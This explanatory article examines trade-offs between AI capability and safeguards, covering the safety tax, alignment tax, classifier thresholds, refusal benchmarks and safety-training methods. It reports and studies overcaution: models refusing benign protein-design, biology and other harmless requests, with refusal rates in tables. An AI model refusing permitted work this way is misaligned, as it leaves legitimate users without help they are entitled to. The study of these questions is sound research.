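# Trade-offs between AI capability and safety safeguards

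## What safeguards cost and how the cost is measured

AI safeguards are measures that aim to prevent harm by limiting, checking or delaying what a model does. Most of the debate about them concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text and computer code, and as agents they carry out long tasks with software tools. Many of their skills are dual use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. A model that can find security holes in software helps both the engineers who fix them and the criminals who exploit them.

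A safeguard makes sense if the harm it prevents outweighs the burden it puts on everyone else. The two are hard to compare because the burden takes several forms and falls on different people, and the prevented harm never happened.

### Capability and usefulness

A model's capability is what it can do when someone prompts and equips it well and nothing blocks it. Its usefulness is what a user gets from it after refusals, delays, interruptions and the price. A refusal, in which the model declines a request or a filter blocks it, reduces usefulness without changing capability.

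This difference arose in tests of Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2026. When Anthropic's filters block a request to Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which is called a fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its composite index, mostly science questions, and published a score that blended the two models' answers. Vals AI, another tester, published one score that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. All of these scores measure usefulness, under different assumptions about the value of a fallback answer.

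Vals AI also reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback. Both can be true, because a filter that most customers never notice can block almost all of a biologist's requests. An average over all users is therefore a poor guide to which users the filter affects.

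The terms "controllable" and "consistent" also matter for long-range plans. A capability is controllable if developers can add, remove or withhold it without much change to other capabilities. It is consistent if it works reliably across similar tasks, settings and repeated attempts.

### The main kinds of safeguard

In safety training, developers change the model itself by rewarding the answers they want until it declines harmful requests on its own. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller, AI system that scores requests, outputs or actions and can block them. Human approval and monitoring are both forms of oversight. Under human approval, an agent pauses before a risky step, such as deleting files, until a person agrees. Monitoring lets the agent keep working while people or automated systems, which can stop it, check its actions or written reasoning.

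Other safeguards govern who gets the model and when. Restricted access reserves a model, or some of its functions, for chosen users. A common version is verified access, in which a company loosens the safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Delayed release holds back a finished model while its developer tests it or outsiders prepare for it. Developers usually combine several of these measures because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

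Outsiders can find it hard to tell which safeguard produced a refusal. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models questions about protein design and collected 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models. The stated reason for 99.8% of these refusals fell into the same category, safety policy. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a filter with a few fixed templates, and they treat their results as a measurement of Anthropic's whole service, model and filters together.

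### What a safeguard can take away

Safety training can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety, a loss known as the safety tax. Researchers measure it by running the same standard tests before and after the training, and they have found losses particularly in reasoning.

A second cost is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers measure it with harmless requests that sound dangerous, and *XSTest* and *OR-Bench* are two widely used collections of these. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a typical procedure. The researchers gave a model 962 prompts from *OR-Bench* and 214 from *XSTest*, and a second language model labelled each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of responses with either refusal label. The result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal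 for Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, but Vals AI saw the same model refuse almost every request in biology.

Over-refusal and the safety tax can change independently. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers varied the parts of refusals used to train small open models, to try to reduce false refusals. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and common sense barely changed. This means that over-refusal can be reduced without damaging the model, but also that a good score on such tests is no evidence that a model answers harmless questions.

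Delays and interruptions do the most harm when a model works as an agent. As Weidener and colleagues point out, a refusal in the middle of an automated research pipeline ends the run rather than making the result slightly worse. Even a low error rate adds up quickly over many steps. If a task has 20 steps and a filter wrongly stops 2% of steps, independently of one another, about a third of runs fail.

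Monitoring a model also takes computing power. The usual measure is the monitoring overhead, which is the computing power used for monitoring as a share of what the monitored model uses. Delaying a release costs the developer revenue and deprives everyone else of whatever good the model would have done in the meantime.

### The alignment tax

An older and broader term for such losses is "alignment tax", where alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 speech by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). Christiano used it for the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is simply as competent as possible, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". LessWrong's *alignment tax* summarizes the two ways he saw of dealing with it. Companies and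 governments can be willing to accept the loss, or researchers can reduce it, for instance by advancing algorithms that are easier to align.

Christiano credited the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had made a related argument about time. In the Alignment Forum's *aligning adds time*, Yudkowsky proposed that a careful project would need at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer if that was less. He expected some of the delay to come from longer testing, extra monitoring systems, and people in the loop who limit how fast the work can go, all of which are also common in present-day safeguards. As evidence, he drew analogies to space probes and to NASA software that cost 100 times the normal price per line. These analogies make a delay plausible but cannot show how long it would be.

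Measurement began soon afterwards, when Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested a very light form of alignment in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They put 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each task, and used models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On two tests of Python programming, the conversations made the small models perform markedly worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word, the conversations lowered scores slightly at every size, though changes in formatting affected scores far more. They warned that heavier interventions might still make models less capable.

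The following year, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported a similar pattern in models actually trained with human ratings. The training caused a "severe" drop in small models' test performance. The two larger models, again with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved on tests without worked examples and scored about the same on tests with them.

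Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described three types of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is the performance lost compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to get from a raw model to a sufficiently aligned one. Leike estimated this time at about nine months for GPT-3 and at three months by the time of writing. He counted refusals of legitimate requests as lost performance, so the performance tax covers both the safety tax and over-refusal.

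Leike also proposed a common unit, the extra computing power an aligned model needs to regain its old performance. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the average rises from 1 answer per task to 1.3, so the tax is 30% (Leike gives 40%, but this counts all four answers as extra when one was needed anyway). An advantage of this unit is that it can be converted into money. It does not work for refusals, because more computing power cannot produce an answer that a filter will let through.

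Leike thought even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can switch. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He conceded that the products also differed in other ways.

The tax can also be negative, meaning that safety training makes the model more useful. A raw language model just continues the text it receives, whereas OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions. In the comparisons that Leike cites, people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion. This large gain came from training the model to help. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, so a single before-and-after comparison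 can show a net gain even if the part of the training that teaches refusal made the model less useful.

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a mathematical definition of the term. It assumes that safety and each skill correspond to directions in the space of a model's internal states. For a skill at an angle α to the safety direction, the tax rate is τ = cos²α. If training can change the internal states by only a fixed amount, √(1 − τ) is the share of the greatest possible safety gain that can be achieved without reducing the skill. That share is 100% at 90 degrees and about 87% at 60 degrees. Because squaring removes the sign, τ measures how tightly safety and the skill are coupled, but not whether the coupling produces a tax or a bonus, which depends on which way the two directions point relative to each other.

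Young splits τ into a part set by the structure of the data and a part caused by crowding many concepts into limited space. The second part shrinks as models grow, provided the number of skills involved grows more slowly than the model. This would fit the large taxes on small models in the Anthropic experiments, although small models may also just handle long prompts poorly, as Askell and colleagues supposed. Young suggests plotting the tax on each task against model size, because scaling will not remove a tax that levels off above zero.

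### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

Developers would like to eliminate the performance loss that safeguards cause, but a sensible developer deliberately accepts that some harmless requests will be blocked.

A false positive occurs when a safeguard blocks a harmless request or action, and a false negative occurs when it lets a harmful one through. A classifier gives each request a score, and its operator picks the threshold above which it blocks requests. Lowering the threshold lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones, so reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier.

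When harmful requests are rare, even a filter that seems accurate can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The filter catches 95 harmful requests and misses 5, but it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so under 2% of the requests it flags are harmful.

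### When to block

Whether such a filter is too strict depends on what the two errors cost. Let *H* be the cost of a missed harm, *B* the cost of a wrongly blocked request, and *p* the probability that a particular request is harmful. Answering the request costs *pH* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is cheaper when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

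If blocking a harmless request is as bad as allowing a harmful one, the operator should block any request that is more likely harmful than not. If allowing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad, the operator should block any request with more than a 1 in 10,001 chance of being harmful, or about 0.01%. This means blocking some requests that have a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of being harmless.

With *H* at 10,000 *B*, the service in the example has these options:

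| Policy | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests blocked | Total cost, in units of *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Use the filter | 5 | about 5,000 | about 55,000 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 999,900 | 999,900 |

The filter whose blocks are wrong 98% of the time removes almost 95% of the total cost. With these values, closing the service would be very slightly better than running it without a filter.

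The operator should consider a stricter setting. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 99 of the 100 harmful requests. The four extra catches are worth 40,000 *B*, so they justify up to 40,000 more wrong blocks, which would raise the false positive rate from 0.5% to about 4.5%. At that rate, only about one block in 450 would be correct. Most of the requests blocked by a well-set filter against catastrophic harm will therefore be harmless.

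Developers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, and they call these requests a safety margin. Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model is more skilled at cybersecurity. Anthropic counts blocked requests as false positives only if they are "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes harmless requests inside the margin. The user gets no answer in either case, so published false positive rates are comparable only if developers count the margin in the same way.

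### Refusal rates of real models

Under the rule, many wrong blocks are acceptable, but only if they provide some protection. *RefusalBench* offers a way to check whether they do. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, identical except for the target. The target is an ordinary human protein in the benign version, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms in the dual-use version. A borderline version falls between the two. They counted refusals of benign prompts as false positives and refusals of dual-use prompts as correct detections. Youden's *J* is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false positives, so it is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0 for none.

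| Model (developer) | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything and Llama 3.3 almost nothing, and they are about equally bad at telling dual-use prompts from benign ones. Claude Opus 4.5 refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on that, and it refused more than twice as many benign prompts. On these prompts, no values of *H* and *B* make Opus 4.7 the better choice. The best defence of it would be that a stricter filter resists jailbreaks better, but *RefusalBench* cannot test this because its requests are undisguised.

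The choice between Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.5 does depend on *H*. Ranking by *J* assumes that all the harmful requests together would do as much damage as blocking all the harmless ones. If they would do much more, Opus 4.5 is the better choice despite its lower *J*, because it misses none of them. However, the dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them is only a proxy for catching real misuse. Weidener and colleagues also ran 15 prompts that aimed at harm and had no such purpose, five times each, and both models refused all 75 times. Some of Opus 4.5's apparent advantage in detection may therefore be further over-refusal.

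### Estimating the harm and the probability

The blocking rule is exact, but its inputs are mostly guesses. *B* is the easier one to estimate. A company can ask customers how much a blocked request hurt them, or count the customers who leave. It can also lower *B* by giving a fallback answer, which hurts less than no answer. Under the rule, a lower *B* justifies more blocking.

*H* is far harder to estimate. There are records of losses from ordinary fraud but none for a catastrophe, and informed people can easily disagree about a catastrophe's *H* by a factor of 100. The threshold then varies by almost as much. The operator should block above about 1% if *H* is 100 *B*, and above 0.0001% if *H* is 1,000,000 *B*. *H* includes only the harm that a block would avert, so it is smaller if the user can rephrase the request or get the same help from another model.

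The probability is uncertain for a related reason. Converting a classifier's score into a probability requires knowing what share of requests are harmful, and nobody observes that share directly. With *H* at 10,000 *B*, the filter in the worked example prevents more damage than it does as long as more than about one request in two million is harmful. At one in ten million, it does more damage than it prevents, even though its accuracy is the same. Requests that could lead to mass casualties may well be that rare, and a company could then examine a million conversations without finding one.

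## Safety training and the reasoning ability of open models

The clearest measurements of the safety tax come from open models. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so outsiders can do the safety training themselves and test the same model before and after.

At first the losses looked small. Young recounts that Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported minimal regressions on language tasks in 2022, and that Yong Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that averaging a model's parameters from before and after the training gave the best compromise. Much larger losses appeared in 2025 in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

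### The safety tax experiment

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed a simplified version of the process that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to build its reasoning model R1. A model first goes through reasoning training on problems with worked solutions, then safety training on harmful questions paired with refusals. The researchers started with three existing reasoning models, all built on the same ordinary chat model with 32 billion parameters. They did the safety training themselves, with five passes over 1,000 examples, which took less than 15 minutes on eight high-end chips.

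"Safety Tax" compared two sets of safety training examples. In DirectRefusal, every chain of thought is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, a long chain of thought considers the specific request before the refusal. The paper that introduced SafeChain had reported that training on it could even improve reasoning on some tests.

Three tests measured reasoning: AIME24, which has 30 questions from an American mathematics competition; GPQA, which has multiple-choice science questions at PhD level; and MATH500, which has 500 competition problems. To measure harmfulness, the researchers asked 1,000 harmful questions from a collection called BeaverTails. A second model judged the replies, and the harmful score is the percentage it judged harmful. These are the results for the reasoning model s1.1-32B:

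| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary chat model, so the safety training removed more reasoning ability than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. The AIME24 figures are rough because each question is worth 3.3 points. With DirectRefusal, the model solved over 200 fewer MATH500 problems, a drop too large to be due to chance.

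Reasoning training also made the models less safe. It raised the harmful score from 16.7 to 60.4 in this model, and to 50.7 and 29.5 in the other two. Models that gained more on GPQA also became more harmful, though three models are too few to establish a rule. A developer who adds safety training at the end is therefore partly restoring safety lost during reasoning training.

SafeChain did worse on the other two models. On one that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, it lowered the GPQA score by just 1 point but reduced the harmful score only from 50.7 to 42.1. On the third, LIMO, the GPQA score fell by 8 points and the harmful score rose slightly.

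### What the tax measures

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, turned the idea into a formula. Let *J*(θ₀) be a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems before safety training, and *J*(θ) its score afterwards. The safety tax is

*T* = max(0, *J*(θ₀) − *J*(θ)).

By this measure, the tax on s1.1-32B was 30.9 points for DirectRefusal and 7.1 for SafeChain. The tax is zero if safety training improves reasoning. Because the formula starts from the finished reasoning model, it does not count the safety lost to reasoning training. It also does not count refusals of harmless requests, unless they occur on the reasoning problems.

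The safety tax measures how much reasoning ability a model loses through safety training, but not whether the protection is worth that loss. Many of the questions used to calculate the harmful score have low stakes. One example from Huang and colleagues is a request for the "f word" in Spanish. The response from the model trained on SafeChain wrongly concluded that no Spanish equivalent begins with f, but it was still marked harmful because it listed swear words. A 30-point fall in the harmful score could therefore mean a lot of prevented damage or hardly any.

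### A geometric account of the trade-off

Young's tax rate depends on the angle α between the directions that represent safety and a given skill inside the model. The same theory also yields a curve of the best possible outcomes. Let *B* be the total amount by which training may shift the model's internal states, Δ*S* the gain in safety and Δ*C* the change in the skill. The greatest safety gain for each Δ*C* is

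Δ*S* = Δ*C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − Δ*C*²).

Suppose *B* is 1 and the two directions partly oppose each other, at 120 degrees. If the skill must not change at all, the formula gives a safety gain of 0.87. Giving up 0.1 of the skill raises the gain to 0.91, and reaching the maximum of 1 means giving up 0.5. Most of the safety gain therefore requires no loss of skill, but the loss grows steeply near the maximum. A training run can also end up far below the curve and lose skill for no benefit, as SafeChain did with LIMO.

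The theory treats safety and skills as directions. It also assumes that safety takes up only one or a few directions and that training changes the model too little to move them. A training run that removes almost half of a model's mathematics score probably breaks the last assumption. The theory describes average behaviour, so it does not cover jailbreaks, where an attacker searches for the worst case.

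Young suggests that reasoning suffers more than other skills because it shares internal mechanisms with judgements about safety. Some overlaps may be impossible to remove. For example, persuasive and manipulative writing both require a model of what the reader believes. Young proposed these explanations after the results and does not count their fit as evidence. A real test would measure the angles before safety training and use them to predict which skills will suffer. Young leaves this to future work.

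### Null-space projection

Safety training can make a model safer while leaving its reasoning ability unchanged. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) try to achieve this in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* by removing from each safety update the part that would change the model's behaviour on general tasks.

A toy example with two inputs and one output shows how this works. A layer of a language model multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Here the weights are (1, 2). A mathematics problem gives the inputs (3, 4), so the output is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. A harmful request gives the inputs (2, −1), so the output is 0. Suppose that a higher output on the harmful request makes a refusal more likely, and that safety training would add (2, 1) to the weights.

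The full update would raise the output on the harmful request to 3, but it would also change the output on the mathematics problem from 11 to 21. To prevent this, the method removes the part of the update that points along (3, 4). That part is 0.4 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6), where 0.4 = (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / (3² + 4²). Subtracting it from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6).

| | Weights | Output on the mathematics problem | Output on the harmful request |
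|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, 2) | 11 | 0 |
| Full safety update | (3, 3) | 21 | 3 |
| Projected update | (1.8, 1.4) | 11 | 2.2 |

The projected update keeps 2.2 of the 3 points of safety and leaves the mathematics alone.

A real layer has thousands of inputs. Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts about common sense, mathematics and code through the model and collected each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix *K*. They then split *KK*ᵀ into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly these inputs lie along it. In the toy example, the direction of (3, 4) has the eigenvalue 25 and the perpendicular direction has 0. Training may use only the directions with eigenvalues near zero, the "null space". Since few eigenvalues in a real model are exactly zero, the researchers treat those below 0.0005 as zero, so the protection is approximate.

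The method reduced harmful answers in two ordinary chat models. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful answers fell from 13.8% to 0.5% on the HarmBench safety test and from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench, a harder one. Accuracy on the MATH collection of competition problems went from 74.8% to 75.1%, and the coding score did not change. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 7.5% to 0.2%. The largest loss was in following instructions, where the score dropped from 96.2% to 93.2%. Young attributes the method's few failures to mathematics and coding, which does not match these figures.

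The same training without the projection made the models safe but much worse at general tasks. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model, a common remedy, preserved the general skills but lost much of the safety. Training with the projection did better than either method.

The developer still has to decide how much to protect. If the toy layer also had to protect a second task with inputs in another direction, no free direction would remain and safety training could change nothing. Niu and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they raised the number of general prompts from about 500 to 2,000. General skills held up better, but safety tended to slip, with harmful answers on one test rising from 0.6% to 1.2%. Skills unlike those in the sample of prompts are not guaranteed protection.

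### Rewording the safety data

A different explanation for the tax is that the training examples are worded unlike the model's own writing. Huang and colleagues suspected this because SafeChain, whose chains of thought came from another DeepSeek model, did so little damage to the DeepSeek model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having the model rewrite its training data in its own words.

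The researchers had the model rephrase each chain of thought and each refusal separately. If the new version ran past 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or commented on the instructions instead of following them, they used the original. Then they trained the model as usual. They used three data sets: DirectRefusal; STAR-1, whose examples reason from written safety policies; and R1-ACT, whose examples follow a fixed structure that includes a judgement of harmfulness. Before safety training, their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, s1.1-7B, averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

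| Data set | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, reworded data | Safe answers, original data | Safe answers, reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewording the DirectRefusal data recovered most of the lost reasoning ability, but a loss of 9 to 16 points remained. The pattern was similar in a 32-billion-parameter model, whose reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data and to 60.1% with the reworded data. Rewording also reduced safety somewhat. On a jailbreak test, the larger model gave safe answers 82.0% of the time with the reworded data, down from 91.6% with the original.

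In a further experiment, Xie and colleagues kept the number of examples at 600 and varied the share that the model had reworded. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none reworded to 66.4% with all reworded, and the model's answers to mathematics problems became more like those it gave before safety training. This supports their explanation, but rewording also breaks up stock phrases. Rewording helped most with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, which rely on fixed wording, and least with STAR-1, so repeated phrases may reduce accuracy as much as unfamiliar ones.

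In one run, safety training did not reduce reasoning ability. The researchers used the reworded data to train a small add-on to the 7-billion-parameter model instead of adjusting every parameter. The reasoning score was 59.2%, slightly higher than before training, and 98.7% of answers were safe. Oddly, the same procedure with the original data did not change any of the three safety scores, so the result needs repeating.

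Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples from STAR-1 were enough to make a model refuse harmful requests, raising its share of safe answers from 38.3% to 98.2%. The model could evidently still recognize harmful requests, and reasoning training had only stopped it from refusing them.

Safety training may likewise hide reasoning ability rather than remove it. After training on DirectRefusal, the small model answered only about half of the harmless prompts in *XSTest* and often repeated the stock sentence from its training data. Xie and colleagues think these stock phrases also explain why its answers to mathematics problems looked so different. If they are right, part of the safety tax is over-refusal. The model would have become less useful without losing capability, and a little more training might restore its scores.

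### Rewards that can be checked automatically

The methods described so far try to keep safety training separate from reasoning, whereas Sun and colleagues train both at once. After a warm-up on 100 examples, they reward their model for good responses to harmful prompts and to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. A program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code. For harmful prompts, GPT-4o scores whether the chain of thought recognizes the danger, whether anything in the response is harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the refusal offers useful alternatives. The safety rewards therefore depend on a language model's judgments, although human annotators agreed with them at least 90% of the time.

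At each step, the method calculates one update to improve safety and another to improve reasoning. If they conflict, its projection removes the part of the safety update that opposes the reasoning update. If they agree, it changes nothing, so safety training can still benefit from any overlap. Niu and colleagues' projection, by contrast, removes helpful overlaps along with harmful ones.

| Model size (parameters) | Safety before | Safety after | General skills before | General skills after |
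|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

These averages show almost no tax, but the 7-billion-parameter model still got worse at coding. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 programming problems, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a loss of ten problems. Without the projection, it would have lost two more and scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500, so the projection helps modestly. Sun and colleagues write that the projection eliminates the tax, but their proof rules out only the direct effect of each small update on the kind of problems used in training. Side effects can still add up over many updates.

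Safety training had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics but made it refuse far more harmless prompts. In three over-refusal tests, the model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced this to 22.3% but lowered safety by about 3 points.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Safety training can avoid reasoning losses as large as the 31 points Huang and colleagues found, although they concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable with their two-stage procedure. Xie and colleagues' add-on run used the same kind of model and the same source of refusals but lost no reasoning ability. Sun and colleagues made three reasoning models far safer while the models' average general scores stayed within 2 points of where they began. The 31-point loss came mainly from crude training data and from adjusting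 every parameter with nothing to protect reasoning.

A smaller trade-off is harder to rule out. Each method has a setting that trades some safety for some usefulness, either the number of protected prompts or the share of harmless prompts. A developer who wants the last few points of safety still seems to lose some usefulness, as Young's curve would predict. Nobody has shown that this remaining loss is unavoidable, and progress between early 2025 and late 2026 gives some reason to expect it to shrink further.

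It is also unclear which method is best, because the studies used different models and their scores are not comparable. Niu and colleagues report a score of 74.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark, while Xie and colleagues report 19.2% for the same model on MATH500, a subset of MATH. A gap that large must come from differences in how they ran the tests. Comparisons before and after training within one study are more reliable, because both scores come from the same set-up.

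### What this means for frontier models

The developers of the most capable models do more than add 1,000 refusals at the end of training. Even DeepSeek's last stage for R1 used reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and earns rewards, and aimed to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. Huang and colleagues trained models only to imitate written examples, and they say their result may not carry over. Experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that mixing reasoning problems into safety training helps. When they left those problems out, the 7-billion-parameter model lost a further 2.5 points on MATH500 and 3.6 on LiveCodeBench, with no gain in safety.

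Sun and colleagues also applied their method to the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters and was close to the frontier in January 2025. The share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of responses whose chain of thought correctly identified the risk rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The small drop is an encouraging sign that larger models may lose less capability, but MMLU is a poor substitute for the long mathematical and coding tasks on which smaller models lost the most.

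Outsiders cannot calculate how safety training affected a closed model's scores, because only the developer has the version from before that training. Even a model that scores high afterward might have scored higher without it. Developers could publish the scores from before and after safety training, along with refusal rates on harmless requests. The results would cover only safeguards that teach a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, not those that keep it from acquiring that knowledge, such as filtering the data before training.

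## OpenAI's change from refusing requests to giving safe partial answers

Safety training usually teaches a model to answer or refuse based on the request, but the harm depends on what the answer contains. Someone who asks how to set off fireworks electrically from a distance could receive the licensing and safety rules, a general account of how firing systems work, or exact values for the battery, current and wiring. The rules are harmless, but the exact values could also help someone set off a bomb.

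Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, put a question like this to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in two wordings that asked for the same information. o3 gave every value when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began by asking how to light the material at a distance. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with a new method it calls safe-completion training, withheld the values even when given the engineering version. It explained why, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

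### How the training works

OpenAI trained o3 to reason about a written content policy and then decide whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training keeps this reasoning but lets the model answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a reason and some alternatives.

The larger change comes in reinforcement learning. One grading model scores the safety of each response, *s*, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1, and gives credit for useful alternatives as well as direct answers. The reward is

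*r* = *h* × *s*.

With invented scores, responses to the fireworks question might compare like this:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| General explanation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| General explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

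A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. One weakness of multiplying the scores, shown in the last row, is that a mild violation can raise the reward if it makes the answer more helpful.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior. Under the old version, the model refused anything resembling a request for instructions in wrongdoing. The new test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the model may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms. The model should still consider the user's intent, and refuse even general information to someone who says they want to blow up a building.

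### Safety and helpfulness in OpenAI's tests

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which they trained identically except for the method of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in many other ways, so the gains cannot be attributed entirely to safe completions. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and a reasoning model graded four responses to each.

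| Type of prompt | Effect in the controlled experiment | Change from o3 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | 9 points safer, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, much more helpful | 10 points safer, much more helpful |

A model can score higher on helpfulness for malicious prompts without helping criminals. On the four-point helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and a concrete, acceptable alternative scores 3, so the gain of just over one point in the controlled experiment could come from adding safety advice to refusals.

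The helpfulness scores average only the responses graded safe, so o3's full answer about fireworks would not count. The scores therefore also leave out what a professional who needed those values loses with GPT-5.

Human reviewers chose the more helpful of two responses whether or not both were safe, so their comparison does not have this gap. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they preferred the safe-completion model to the refusal-trained one by 53% to 30% in the controlled experiment, and GPT-5 to o3 by 56% to 32%. They also rated slightly more of the new models' responses safe, 90% against 87% in the controlled experiment and 90% against 85% for GPT-5 and o3. OpenAI had picked the reviewers for their record on office work, so their judgments of technical dangers deserve less weight than their judgments of helpfulness.

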